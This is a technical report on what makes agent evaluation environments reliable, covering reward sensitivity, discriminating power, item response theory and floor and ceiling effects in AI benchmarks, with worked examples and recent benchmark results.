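# Conditions for reliable agent evaluation environments: discriminativeness, immediate feedback and balanced expected scores

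## What it means to test an agent in an environment

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Chess programs, language models that edit code and run tests, and apes pressing buttons in a laboratory all fit this definition. The environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions, such as a game, a simulated website or a cage with a feeding machine. To measure an agent's ability, people usually let it act in a few environments and average its scores. The result may then depend on which environments they chose, just as an exam result may depend on which questions were asked.

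Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, argued that a small sample of environments gives a reliable result only if the environments discriminate between agents, react immediately, and are balanced, so that random play has an expected score of zero. The argument began as an attempt to fix a mathematical definition of intelligence that Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed in *Universal Intelligence*, and the three conditions are hard to understand without that definition.

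### Rewards, observations and actions

Both papers describe testing in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how systems learn from rewards and punishments. Agent and environment take turns. In each interaction the environment sends a reward, which is a number, and an observation; the agent replies with an action, and the next interaction begins. A whole test is then a string r₁o₁a₁r₂o₂a₂ and so on. (Legg and Hutter put the observation before the reward. Nothing of substance depends on it.)

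In the 2010 paper's first example, a chimpanzee has three buttons and faces three cells, one of which holds a ball. The observation is the ball's position, which changes at random. If the chimpanzee presses the button for the ball's cell, it gets a banana, a reward of 1. Otherwise it gets nothing, a reward of 0. The first banana is free, to start the game. A chimpanzee that always presses the matching button gets one banana per interaction. One that presses at random, or always presses the first button, gets a banana about one time in three.

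Formally, the agent is a policy, written π, that gives the probability of each possible action given everything that has happened so far. The environment, written μ, does the same for the next reward and observation. In the banana game, μ assigns probability 1 to a banana after a correct press and probability 0 after a wrong one. Neither definition restricts what goes on inside the agent, so the same framework covers apes and software.

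Rewards convey the task because a test meant for any kind of system cannot assume that the examinee, which could be a chimpanzee, understands language. As Legg and Hutter acknowledge, this makes a low score ambiguous, since the agent may be unable to solve the task or may not yet have found out what the task is.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then took the widest range that they could make precise, namely every environment that a computer program can describe, subject to a limit on total reward. Their measure, universal intelligence, is

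Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of agent π. It is the sum (Σ) of the agent's performance in every environment μ in that range, with each performance multiplied by a weight.

V(π, μ), the agent's performance, is the total reward it can expect to collect in μ over an endless run. To keep this total finite, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The banana game breaks that rule, since the bananas never run out. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore give a second version, for a robot, in which a correct press earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. A robot that always matches has V = 1, and one that always presses the first button has V = 1/3.

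K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed general-purpose computer called the reference machine. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros. Its K is low because a very short program can print it with a loop. A long string with no pattern has a high K because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

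The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of program, so an environment with K = 3 has weight 1/8 and one with K = 10 has weight 1/1024. The weights must be unequal because infinitely many equal positive weights would not have a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to build in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that reasons this way will, on average, do well in the environments that carry most of the weight.

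The definition ranks agents sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low Υ because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation scores higher than both Deep Blue and an agent that acts at random. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer can run, has the highest possible Υ.

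No computer can run the measure either. The sum covers infinitely many environments, and each V requires an endless interaction. K is also uncomputable, because confirming that a program is the shortest one with a given output requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can determine which. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and compare their definition to that of a random sequence, which has no regularity at all. In practice, people check a sequence for a finite list of regularities and accept that the check is weaker than the definition. Legg and Hutter left the corresponding check for intelligence for later.

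### Why a random sample is not enough

Legg and Hutter suggest generating programs at random, letting the agent act for a while in the environment each one describes, and combining the results. K can be replaced with a computable function. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that this approach is not sufficient, although they grant that it looks so.

Hernández Orallo and Dowe first object to the weights. If a tester draws environments with probability 2^(−K), an environment with K = 1 turns up half the time. The tester can discard repeats, but then the sample becomes close to a list of environments in order of length, starting with the shortest. In the paper's illustration, about 16 environments with K of 4 or less carry about 95% of the weight. Their slides for the paper extend this to 256 environments with K of 8 or less, which carry 0.996 of the weight. These counts are loose, since 16 environments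 that each weigh at least 1/16 would already use up all the weight, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact count. Nearly the whole score comes from programs a few bits long, and what such a short program does depends heavily on the choice of reference machine. A brilliant agent that is careless in trivial environments would therefore score badly.

Bill Hibbard proposed excluding small environments by setting a minimum complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that nobody knows where to set the minimum, that weak agents would be left with nothing they can do, and that large environments need longer interactions before a score stabilizes. A high K also doesn't guarantee a hard environment. They describe an environment with two possible actions at each step, in which a single sequence of n actions leads to a complicated region and every other sequence leads to a trivial one. An agent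 acting at random finds the complicated region with probability 1/2ⁿ. For n = 20 that is about one in a million, so almost every agent that didn't already know the sequence would encounter a simple environment, even though the program that defines it is long.

Some environments reveal nothing about the agent, whatever their length. Legg and Hutter described an extreme case, an intricately structured environment in which the reward is maximal no matter what the agent does. Simple cases matter more for sampling, because a program that always outputs the same observation and reward is very short and therefore highly probable on many reference machines. Other programs stop interacting, give rewards at random, or nearly duplicate an environment that the tester has already used.

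Suppose a sample has ten environments, and eight of them give every agent a score of 0.5. In the other two, agent A scores 0.9 and agent B scores 0.4. Their averages over all ten are 0.58 and 0.48, so A's lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. Only two of the ten environments help to distinguish the agents. If the other eight gave random scores instead, B could come out ahead by luck.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test by sampling random programs in a tiny programming language called BF, and it worked fairly well. With 100,000 interactions per environment, the agents ranked in the expected order, from random play at zero, through several simple learners, to an approximation of AIXI at the top. But Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples for every agent except the slowest, and they filtered the programs. They discarded those that lacked an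 instruction to read the agent's actions or to write an output, and those that needed more than 1,000 computing steps to answer an action. They also reversed the sign of the rewards in half the cases so that random play would average zero, an idea they credit to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe. Each of these steps roughly corresponds to one of the three conditions.

### The three conditions

The 2010 paper describes averaging over environments as a natural idea if it doesn't matter how many environments there are or how long each one takes. Getting a reliable result from a small sample and a small number of interactions requires choosing the environments carefully, and the paper introduces its conditions for this purpose.

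The environments must be discriminative, because one in which able and inept agents score alike takes up testing time without helping to compare them. They must react immediately, because even a test with few interactions becomes impractical if the agent waits hours for each response. They must also be balanced in their expected scores, because otherwise an agent's score mixes points earned by acting at random with points earned by ability, and an average over different environments becomes meaningless.

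Hernández-Orallo and Dowe formalize discriminativeness by requiring that, at every point, the agent's next few actions can still change its total reward. For balanced scores, they require a random agent to have an expected score of exactly 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. They account for immediate feedback through a computable measure of complexity that increases with the environment's slowest response time.

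The 2010 paper does not present the three conditions as sufficient. The same passage also calls for a computable measure of complexity and a way to fit the sample to the examinee's level. The paper reports no trial of the resulting test. It lists implementation and experiment first among future work and acknowledges that much remains to be done on reliability. It therefore supports the conditions by arguing that tests go wrong without them, which is weaker than demonstrating that rankings stay stable when the conditions are met.

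### Reliability and validity

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use the word "reliable" loosely. Here, a test ranks agents reliably if a new sample of environments of the same kind would put the same agents in the same order. The scores can change as long as the order doesn't, as when the new sample is harder for every agent and all the scores fall. Rankings seem to be more stable than scores. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), a comparison across eight agent benchmarks, cheaper evaluations preserved the order of the agents better than their absolute scores.

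*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) contains a check of this kind. Its benchmark ranks 25 entries on public tasks and again on a held-out set, and the two rankings agree with a Kendall's τ of 0.87. This statistic is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so about 93 or 94 of every 100 pairs keep the same order. Single runs were much less steady. Only 79% gave the same verdict under all three random seeds, though averaging removed most of that noise.

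Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, point out that a system can also repeat its results faithfully in one testing setup while its rank depends heavily on that setup. They show that reliability depends on what is being ranked. Present-day agents usually combine a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. On a coefficient from 0 to 1, current leaderboards rank fixed combinations of model and scaffold with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, but the underlying models with only 0.148 to 0.841. In this report, "agent" means the whole combination, because the combination receives observations and acts.

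A test is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls this construct validity, a term from psychology. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the textbook view that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity. A hundred variations on the banana game might rank a group of agents in the same order every time, but that would still be a ranking of how well they match balls to buttons. Similarly, in automatic grading, a fixed rule that marks answers by matching text returns the same verdict every time, and if the rule is bad, it is "reliable and wrong simultaneously", as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) puts it. Adding tasks does not help, because this kind of error shifts the expected score itself.

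This problem appeared early in the work that led to the three conditions. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, tested people and Q-learning in small artificial environments with three, six and nine states. Q-learning is a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward each action has led to in each state. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than the algorithm. They suspect that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than humans. If they are right, new samples of such environments could keep producing the same result, but it would be poor evidence about whether the people or the algorithm had more general intelligence.

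## Environments where actions change the reward

The requirement that environments be discriminative is, at its core, that agents' actions affect their rewards, since otherwise an able agent and an inept one couldn't earn different scores. In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) uses the term more broadly to mean that different kinds of intelligent system should get different results, in line with their real intelligence. A tester can't check that without already knowing how intelligent the systems are. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe formalize a weaker condition that depends only on the environment. It requires that the agent's next few actions can always still change its total reward.

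### Constant rewards, random rewards and dead ends

An environment with a constant reward makes every agent tie. One that ignores the agent and gives a reward of 0 or 1 by coin flip is worse, because it gives equal agents unequal scores. Over 100 interactions the average reward has a standard deviation of 0.05, so two equally able agents will often end up several hundredths apart. As Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out, truly random rewards are highly complex if environments must be deterministic, so they would seldom appear in a sample that favours short programs. A short program can still produce rewards that look random, for example by printing the digits of π, but all agents then tie because they receive the same digits in the same order.

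Dead ends are harder to spot, because the environment may be a good test until the agent reaches one. A dead end is a point after which the rewards no longer depend on the agent. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents demonstration software for AIXI-style agents, describes the unpleasant kind, a trap with very low reward and no way out, where no policy does better than any other. A dead end can also be pleasant, with a high reward whatever the agent does. If an agent reaches either kind at the tenth of 1,000 interactions, the remaining 990 reveal nothing more about it.

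Legg and Hutter's limit on the total reward still allows environments with dead ends. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the example of an environment that satisfies the limit but is useless for evaluation, because it gives a reward of 1 after the first action and 0 forever after.

### The definition, clause by clause

Definition 7 of the 2010 paper excludes all these cases. A deterministic environment is n-actions reward-sensitive if, after every sequence of actions a₁…aₖ, there are two continuations b₁…bₘ and c₁…cₘ, with m no greater than n, such that

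R(a₁…aₖb₁…bₘ) ≠ R(a₁…aₖc₁…cₘ)

where R is the sum of the rewards that a sequence of actions earns.

The words "every sequence of actions" include foolish actions as well as sensible ones. Even after an agent has done everything wrong for an hour, its actions must still be able to affect its rewards. It may be stuck in a "hole", where rewards are poor for a while, as long as there is a way out or a choice between better and worse rewards inside.

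Both continuations start from the same history, so earlier rewards cancel out and any difference must come from b and c. They also have the same length, so an agent can't create a difference by playing longer. Two such continuations are enough, however many others there are, so most actions may have no effect.

The definition covers only deterministic environments, in which the same actions always bring the same rewards. The authors say it is easy to extend to random environments by comparing expected sums of rewards, much as one can compare a fair die with a loaded one. Their button game shows that these expected sums must take account of what the agent has already observed, including where the ball is now. The ball lands in a random cell each time, so every sequence of presses fixed in advance earns the same on average, one third of the available reward. The choice of presses changes the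 expected reward only if the agent looks at the ball first.

The definition sets no minimum size for the difference. In the version of the button game with shrinking rewards, a correct press is worth 1/2 in the first round and less than a millionth by the twentieth. The paper gives this game as an example of the strictest setting, n = 1, because every press can change the total, but after twenty rounds the change is too small to notice. A footnote suggests an optional requirement that the two sums differ by at least the gap between the largest and smallest possible rewards, provided n is much greater than 1. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gap is 1, and the shrinking game fails because the rewards remaining after the first round add up to only 1/2.

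### How large n should be

The number n limits how many interactions an agent may need before its choices can affect its total reward. Without this limit, an environment could give a reward of 0 for thousands of interactions before its rewards began to depend on the agent's actions, so the authors recommend a small n.

One of their examples, which they use for a different purpose, shows how the limit works. The environment returns the same observation and reward every time, except when the interaction number is a power of 2. Then a complicated formula calculates the output from the agent's earlier actions. A test of 1,000 interactions would contain only ten such interactions, at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. If n is 100, the environment fails the definition, because after interaction 128 the agent has to wait until 256 for the next reward that it can influence. A larger n only postpones the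 failure, because the gaps keep doubling.

The limit also has to fit the length of the test. If the tester allows 50 interactions but sets n at 1,000, the environment could satisfy the definition while giving a constant reward throughout the test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require n to be no greater than the number of interactions allowed, and they say that making the two equal is a good choice.

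Setting n equal to the length of the test seems too lenient. If both are 50, an environment could pass even though the first press decides between a reward of 1 and 0, the next 49 presses do nothing, and the 51st counts again. It passes because at every point there is a press within the next 50 that matters, but the whole score during the test depends on the first press. With n = 5, the test would include at least ten separate stretches in which the agent's choices could change the total.

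Checking the definition by trial is laborious. With three actions and n = 10, a tester would have to compare 59,049 continuations to establish that a single point is a dead end, and an endless environment has infinitely many points. Designing a class of environments that all meet the definition is more practical. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe one class made of finite state machines, in which each state has a fixed reward and three actions lead from state to state. They require that the agent can get from each state to any state with a different reward, and conclude that these environments are reward-sensitive.

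The definition requires that the agent can choose between rewards as well as reach them. For example, a machine with two states, one worth +1 and the other −1, doesn't meet this requirement if all three actions lead to the other state. The agent can always reach a different reward, but it can't avoid doing so, and every sequence of actions of a given length earns the same total.

A later class of environments, described by Insa Cabrera (2010) in *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes*, closes this gap. The agent moves between cells, and an object called Good leaves positive rewards behind it while an object called Evil leaves negative ones. From every cell, at least two of the possible actions must lead to different cells. Insa Cabrera reports that Hernández-Orallo proved that the whole class is reward-sensitive.

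### Second chances

Researchers in reinforcement learning often exclude traps with a different condition, ergodicity. It applies to Markov decision processes, environments in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call such an environment ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any possible observation in one or more steps. The agent can therefore always recover from a bad decision.

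Theorists often judge a learning agent by whether its behaviour eventually becomes the best possible in its current situation. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an agent that jumps into a trap passes this test, because nothing it could do from there would be better. Theorists therefore have a good reason to want every state to stay within reach, since an agent then can't pass by trapping itself.

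An environment can be ergodic without being reward-sensitive, and vice versa. The two-state machine above is ergodic because the agent keeps returning to both states, but the agent's actions change nothing. An environment where a door locks behind the agent isn't ergodic, but it can be reward-sensitive if the agent's actions still affect its rewards on the other side.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reject ergodicity because many real environments give no second chance. They argue that agents that always have second chances tend to become greedier and less reflective, and succeed more easily than they would in general. They offer no experiment in support, but the argument is plausible, since an agent that can undo any mistake loses little by acting without thinking first. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) makes a related point about learning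 algorithms, arguing that much of the field "assumes away the problem" of exploring safely and that algorithms designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically elsewhere.

Results from Insa Cabrera give some indication of how much easier such environments are. He compared a random agent with an "observer", which has extra information that helps it find Good, in 100 randomly generated worlds per setting. In worlds with four cells and three actions, where the agent might be unable to return to a cell it had left, the observer averaged 0.50 or 0.57 over 100,000 interactions, depending on whether the program relocated Good and Evil during the run. In worlds of the same size where every cell could be reached from every other, it averaged 0.65 or 0.68. The random agent stayed near zero throughout. The difference between the two kinds of world disappeared with six cells and six actions,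 probably because extra connections make it rare for a cell to be cut off. The observer averaged 0.76 or 0.78 in both.

As the authors expected, success came more easily in the small worlds with second chances. But the gap between the informed agent and the random one was also wider there, so one-way moves made the agents harder to tell apart in this experiment. It had only two agents, though, and neither had to learn anything.

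In practice the authors include fewer irreversible choices than their argument suggests. In their state machines, and in a grid world they describe, the agent can get from anywhere to anywhere. They also recommend letting a random agent play each environment for a while before the test, to get past any meaningless opening. If the environment contains a door that locks, the random agent may go through it first, and the examinee will never face that choice.

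Many mistakes in board games are irreversible. In draughts, for example, there are positions where every move leads to a loss, assuming a sufficiently able opponent. If the score records only who won, such a position is a dead end because the player's moves can change how they lose but not their score. Against a weaker opponent, the player might still avoid losing from the same position, so whether it is a dead end depends on the whole environment, including the opponent.

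The proposed fix is to change the scoring. Points can depend on the moves and the position before the defeat, so that losing in 45 moves scores higher than losing in 25. A player in a lost position then has a reason to defend well, and the quality of its defence helps the tester compare it with other players. The new scoring also changes the task slightly. If long games earned too many points, an agent could do better by dragging out a loss than by taking a risk to save the game, so the bonus has to stay smaller than the difference between a loss and a draw.

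### Two doors

Suppose an environment has two unmarked doors. Every interaction gives a reward of +1 forever behind one door and −1 forever behind the other. An agent that chooses at random has an expected score of zero, so the environment is balanced. But the score depends entirely on which door the agent chooses, and ability doesn't help it choose.

However long the test runs, an agent that guesses gets an average reward of either 1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 1. If it made a new, independent guess for +1 or −1 in every interaction, the standard deviation of its average reward would fall to 0.1 after a hundred interactions. Two equal agents choose different doors half the time, and then one averages 1 and the other −1.

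This environment fails the reward-sensitivity condition for every value of n, because nothing the agent does behind either door can change its reward. It passes with a small change. Suppose the agent earns 1 or 0.5 in each interaction behind the good door, depending on which of two buttons it presses, and −0.5 or −1 behind the bad door. Every press now affects the reward, so the environment is reward-sensitive even with n = 1. It also meets the optional threshold once n reaches 4, since four presses can shift the total by 2, the full width of the scale. Random play still averages zero, and the worst possible player behind the good door averages 0.5, one point more than the best possible player behind the bad one.

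A stricter condition would exclude the altered doors. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* considers only environments in which the best long-run average reward is still achievable after any finite sequence of actions. An agent that goes through the bad door can no longer achieve it. This condition can't replace reward sensitivity, because an environment with a constant reward satisfies it trivially. Using both would exclude blind choices like this one, but also many irreversible choices that an agent could make well by paying attention. If the doors had carried a clue, a score that depended on the choice would be evidence of ability.

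For the same reason, requiring reward sensitivity can exclude useful tests. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the example of a delivery robot that cannot recover from being destroyed. If its reward stays constant after that, the environment contains a dead end and fails Definition 7. But a test that careful robots survive and careless ones don't would distinguish them very well. Although the interactions after the robot is destroyed waste time, the ones before may be the most informative in the test.

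### A password

An environment can also meet the definition but separate almost no agents from one another. Suppose an agent has two buttons and must enter a password of 20 presses. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The agent must re-enter the whole password for each further reward, and it gets no hint about which presses were right.

The environment is reward-sensitive with n = 39. In the worst case, the agent has just made a mistake on the first press of an attempt. It needs 19 more presses to finish that attempt and another 20 to enter the password correctly. If it enters anything else, it gets nothing, so there are always two continuations with different total rewards.

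There are 2²⁰ possible passwords, however, so a random attempt has a one in 1,048,576 chance of succeeding. A test of 10,000 interactions has room for 500 attempts, which give a random agent about one chance in 2,100 of earning any reward. An agent that never repeats a failed attempt has almost the same chance. Even with the 100,000 interactions that Legg and Veness allowed in their longest tests, the chance would be about one in 210, so nearly all agents, good and bad, would score exactly 0.

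The tie comes from the length of the test as well as the environment. A methodical agent is certain to find the password within about 21 million presses. If it also remembers the password, it can collect a reward every 20 presses, while a forgetful agent goes back to guessing. In a long enough test, these two agents would get clearly different scores.

Another exception is an agent with the password built in, which gets a perfect score from the start without learning anything. In any deterministic environment, one agent's performance is a fixed list of actions, and a second agent that repeats the list will get the same score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) proves that no deterministic environment can be a good measure of intelligence by itself.

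Lowering n excludes this password but doesn't remove the difficulty. With 16 buttons, a five-press password is just as hard to guess, and n = 9 is enough to satisfy the definition. With 1,048,576 buttons, only one of which gives a reward, n = 1 is enough. The definition limits how many steps away a different reward can be, but it doesn't require that an agent be likely to find it.

The same problem can occur in an environment that seems to work. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment with a complicated region that almost no agent reaches. If actions affect rewards in its simple regions too, the environment is reward-sensitive, and agents may well get different scores in it. The tester would then record a result for a complex environment, although nearly all the agents had in effect been tested on an easy one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe conclude that agents typically experience environments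 as much simpler than they are.

Reward sensitivity therefore excludes environments in which no agent could do better than another, but it does not guarantee that the agents in a given test will get different scores. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe the restriction as "simply a practical thing". They would also have liked highly diverse environments, in which different actions usually lead to quite different situations, but they considered this extremely difficult, if not impossible, to formalize. Whether an environment separates agents depends on which agents take the test, and the only way to find out may be to let some of them try it.

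## How well an environment separates agents of different ability

An environment's discriminating power is how strongly scores in it vary with ability, for a given population of agents. Wide variation in scores isn't enough, because it can come from luck, as it does with the two unmarked doors. Discriminating power also depends on the population. The banana game separates a chimpanzee that understands the buttons from one that presses at random, but two chimpanzees that both understand them will tie.

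Which of two benchmarks separates agents better can depend on how capable the agents are. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard on tasks from OSWorld and its harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at its lowest both scored 91.6% on OSWorld, but 76.9% and 35.3% on OSWorld 2.0. The easier benchmark was better at separating two weaker agents, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5V Turbo, both with reasoning switched off. They scored 75.6% and 57.8% on OSWorld, but 3.2% and 1.5% on OSWorld 2.0.

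In benchmarks like these, each task is a small environment with its own score, so each task has its own discriminating power. A benchmark can contain some tasks that separate agents well and others that don't separate them at all.

### Generating a population of agents

*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) generates thousands of short random programs, each of which is a policy, and runs them all in the environment, so the agents' abilities don't have to be known in advance. It then sorts the results by the complexity of each program, approximated by its compressed length. If many simple policies do well, the environment is easy.

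To quantify this, he first sets a target reward. With a tolerance of 25%, the target is three quarters of the way from the policies' average reward to their best. He then draws policies at random, favoring simple ones, and finds the smallest number of draws, N, that gives at least an even chance of including one that meets the target. The difficulty is log₂ N, which is 3 when N is 8 and about 10 when N is 1,000.

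The same numbers, read in the other direction, give an environment response curve. The horizontal axis is ability, written θ (theta), where an agent of ability θ can in effect search through 2^θ policies and keep the best. The vertical axis is the reward that such a search has a 50% chance of reaching. The environment separates agents well where the curve is steep, because slightly more ability brings much more reward, but not where it is flat, because more ability brings no more reward.

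Hernández-Orallo tried the method on elementary cellular automata. He used a ring of 21 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. The agent occupies one cell and sees the contents of that cell and its neighbours. It can stay or move one cell, and it can leave its cell's content alone, flip it, or set it to 0 or 1. Its reward ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when there are more 1s nearby.

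He ran 1,900 random programs and 100 random agents for 300 steps each under four of the rules. For the response curves, he ran the programs one after another without a reset, so each started from the state the previous one had left. He then repeated the experiment with 9,500 programs.

| Rule | Average reward (1,900 programs) | Best reward (1,900) | Difficulty at 25% tolerance (1,900) | Best reward (9,500) | Difficulty at 25% tolerance (9,500) |
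|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 3.55 | 0.99 | 3.68 |
| 110 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 3.10 | 0.81 | 8.87 |
| 122 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 7.38 | 0.82 | 7.55 |
| 164 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 8.34 | 0.50 | 9.39 |

In the smaller experiment, about 12 programs were enough for an even chance of meeting the target under rule 184, while rule 164 required more than 300. Testing only random agents would not have shown this difference, because their scores clustered tightly under each rule and gave little indication of how much better an able agent could do.

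Difficulty estimates can be fragile. Rule 110's difficulty rose from 3.10 to 8.87 in the larger experiment, or from about 9 programs to about 470, probably because the larger population happened to contain a better program. The best reward rose from 0.74 to 0.81, which raised the target from about 0.70 to 0.75, and apparently far fewer programs could reach it.

The method also measures difficulty better than discriminating power, for which it gives no single number. Hernández-Orallo judges discriminating power from the shapes of curves and histograms, and he found it hard to tell whether it was high or low under rule 184, where rewards bunched near 0, 0.5 and 1. Complexity is also a rough substitute for ability. When every program started from a fresh environment, the correlation between complexity and reward was only 0.03 to 0.17. The programs receive observations but not rewards, so they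 cannot learn what the task is, and learning this is a large part of what universal intelligence is supposed to measure. He published a journal version in 2015 with a second example, in which agents act as predators or prey.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists use to design and analyse exams, starts from the results of real test-takers. In one common version, the probability that an agent of ability θ passes a task is

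P(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the task's difficulty, and an agent whose ability equals b passes half the time. The task's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. If a = 1, an agent one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time and an agent one unit below passes 27%. If a = 3, the figures are 95% and 5%.

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes a standard way to estimate θ, a and b, none of which is known in advance, from one table of results. The method starts with a rough guess at each agent's ability, such as the number of tasks it passed, and finds the values of a and b that best fit the results. It then uses those values to improve the guesses about ability, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. This handles unknown abilities differently from generating policies,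 but a task's estimated difficulty and discrimination may change if different agents are tested.

The theory also gives a formula for how much a task's result helps to estimate an agent's ability. This quantity, called information, equals a²P(1 − P). Information adds up over tasks, and more information means a smaller margin of error in the ability estimate.

For a fixed value of a, information is greatest when P is one half, because the result is then hardest to predict. P(1 − P) is 0.25 for a task that the agent passes half the time, but only 0.0196 for one that it passes 98% of the time. It therefore takes about thirteen of the easier tasks to give as much information as one that the agent passes half the time. The same is true of tasks that the agent passes only 2% of the time.

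High discrimination is an advantage only when an agent's ability is close to the task's difficulty. For an agent whose ability equals the difficulty b, a task with discrimination a = 3 gives nine times as much information as one with a = 1. For an agent two units above b, it gives only about a fifth as much, because that agent is almost certain to pass the more discriminating task. A task with very high discrimination sorts agents into two groups with few mistakes but hardly helps to rank the agents within each group.

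### When abler agents do worse

If a task's discrimination, a, is negative, its curve slopes downwards, and agents that do well on the other tasks are less likely to pass it. The formula for information squares a, so a task with a = −2 is in principle as informative as one with a = 2, provided that the tester counts failure as a sign of ability. An ordinary average gives credit for passing, so including the task partly cancels out the evidence from the others.

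Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo looked for such tasks in two collections of video games that were standard tests for AI in the 2010s. For 49 Atari games, they gathered the published results of about 40 learning programs and counted a game as passed if the program scored at least as well as a human. No program passed Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man or five other games, and every program passed Krull. They had to drop these eight games because the model can't be fitted to a game on which every program gets the same result. Four of the remaining 41 games had negative discrimination. In the second collection, from a 2015 competition with 23 programs, six of the 154 games and game variants had negative discrimination.

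One of the four Atari games was Tennis. An agent needs fairly elaborate play to win its first point, but it can avoid heavy losses by never serving. A crude agent that never serves may therefore outscore a better one that tries to play and loses. Negative discrimination in a case like this points to a fault in the scoring.

A task may also have negative discrimination because it requires a skill that the rest of the benchmark neglects, or because the apparently able agents are specialists whose methods work on most of the tasks but fail on this one. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest that it may be useful to add more tasks like these outliers. Deleting every task with negative discrimination would make the benchmark more consistent, but could also make it narrower.

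The estimates are imprecise with so few agents. Tennis had a discrimination of −0.13, which is close to zero, and a few different results might have made it positive. The steepest Atari game had a discrimination of 58. Taken literally, this means that an agent's chance of passing rises from 1% to 99% within 0.16 units of ability. More plausibly, nearly all the agents above some level passed and nearly all those below it failed, so the data couldn't determine how steep the curve was. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate such values well.

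### Floors and ceilings

A test has a floor effect if most agents score close to the minimum, and a ceiling effect if most score close to the maximum. In either case, the test can't separate those agents, however different their abilities are.

The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result to be at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. The other agents scored between 0 and 2.5%, so close together that a single project could change their order. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index now clearly separates Claude Fable 5.2 from the other two because the best agents score well above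 zero.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics questions run by the research group Epoch AI, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. No later system can beat that score by more than 2.4 points, but the questions may still separate weaker systems.

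A benchmark can have an average score in the middle of the range and still fail to separate agents of different ability. Suppose every agent scores 50%. They may each have an even chance on every task, or they may all pass the same half of the tasks and fail the other half. In the second case, every task is either too easy or too hard for these agents, so the benchmark would probably not separate a slightly better agent from the rest.

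Results for individual tasks reveal this problem. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks at its lowest reasoning setting. It earned full marks on 42 tasks in every run and never earned full marks on six, so only two tasks gave mixed results. Bulut analysed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix 500 real software bugs. Twenty-seven tasks went unsolved in every run, so they had no influence on the ranking. They could become useful for testing more capable agents, unless the tasks themselves are faulty.

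### Keeping the ranking with fewer tasks

If some tasks contribute little to the ranking, a tester can save time and money by leaving them out. Aggarwal and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-5.4 on a single benchmark of long computer tasks at about $4,000. In *From Tasks to Tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) lists diversity, difficulty and discriminating power as possible criteria for choosing which tasks to keep.

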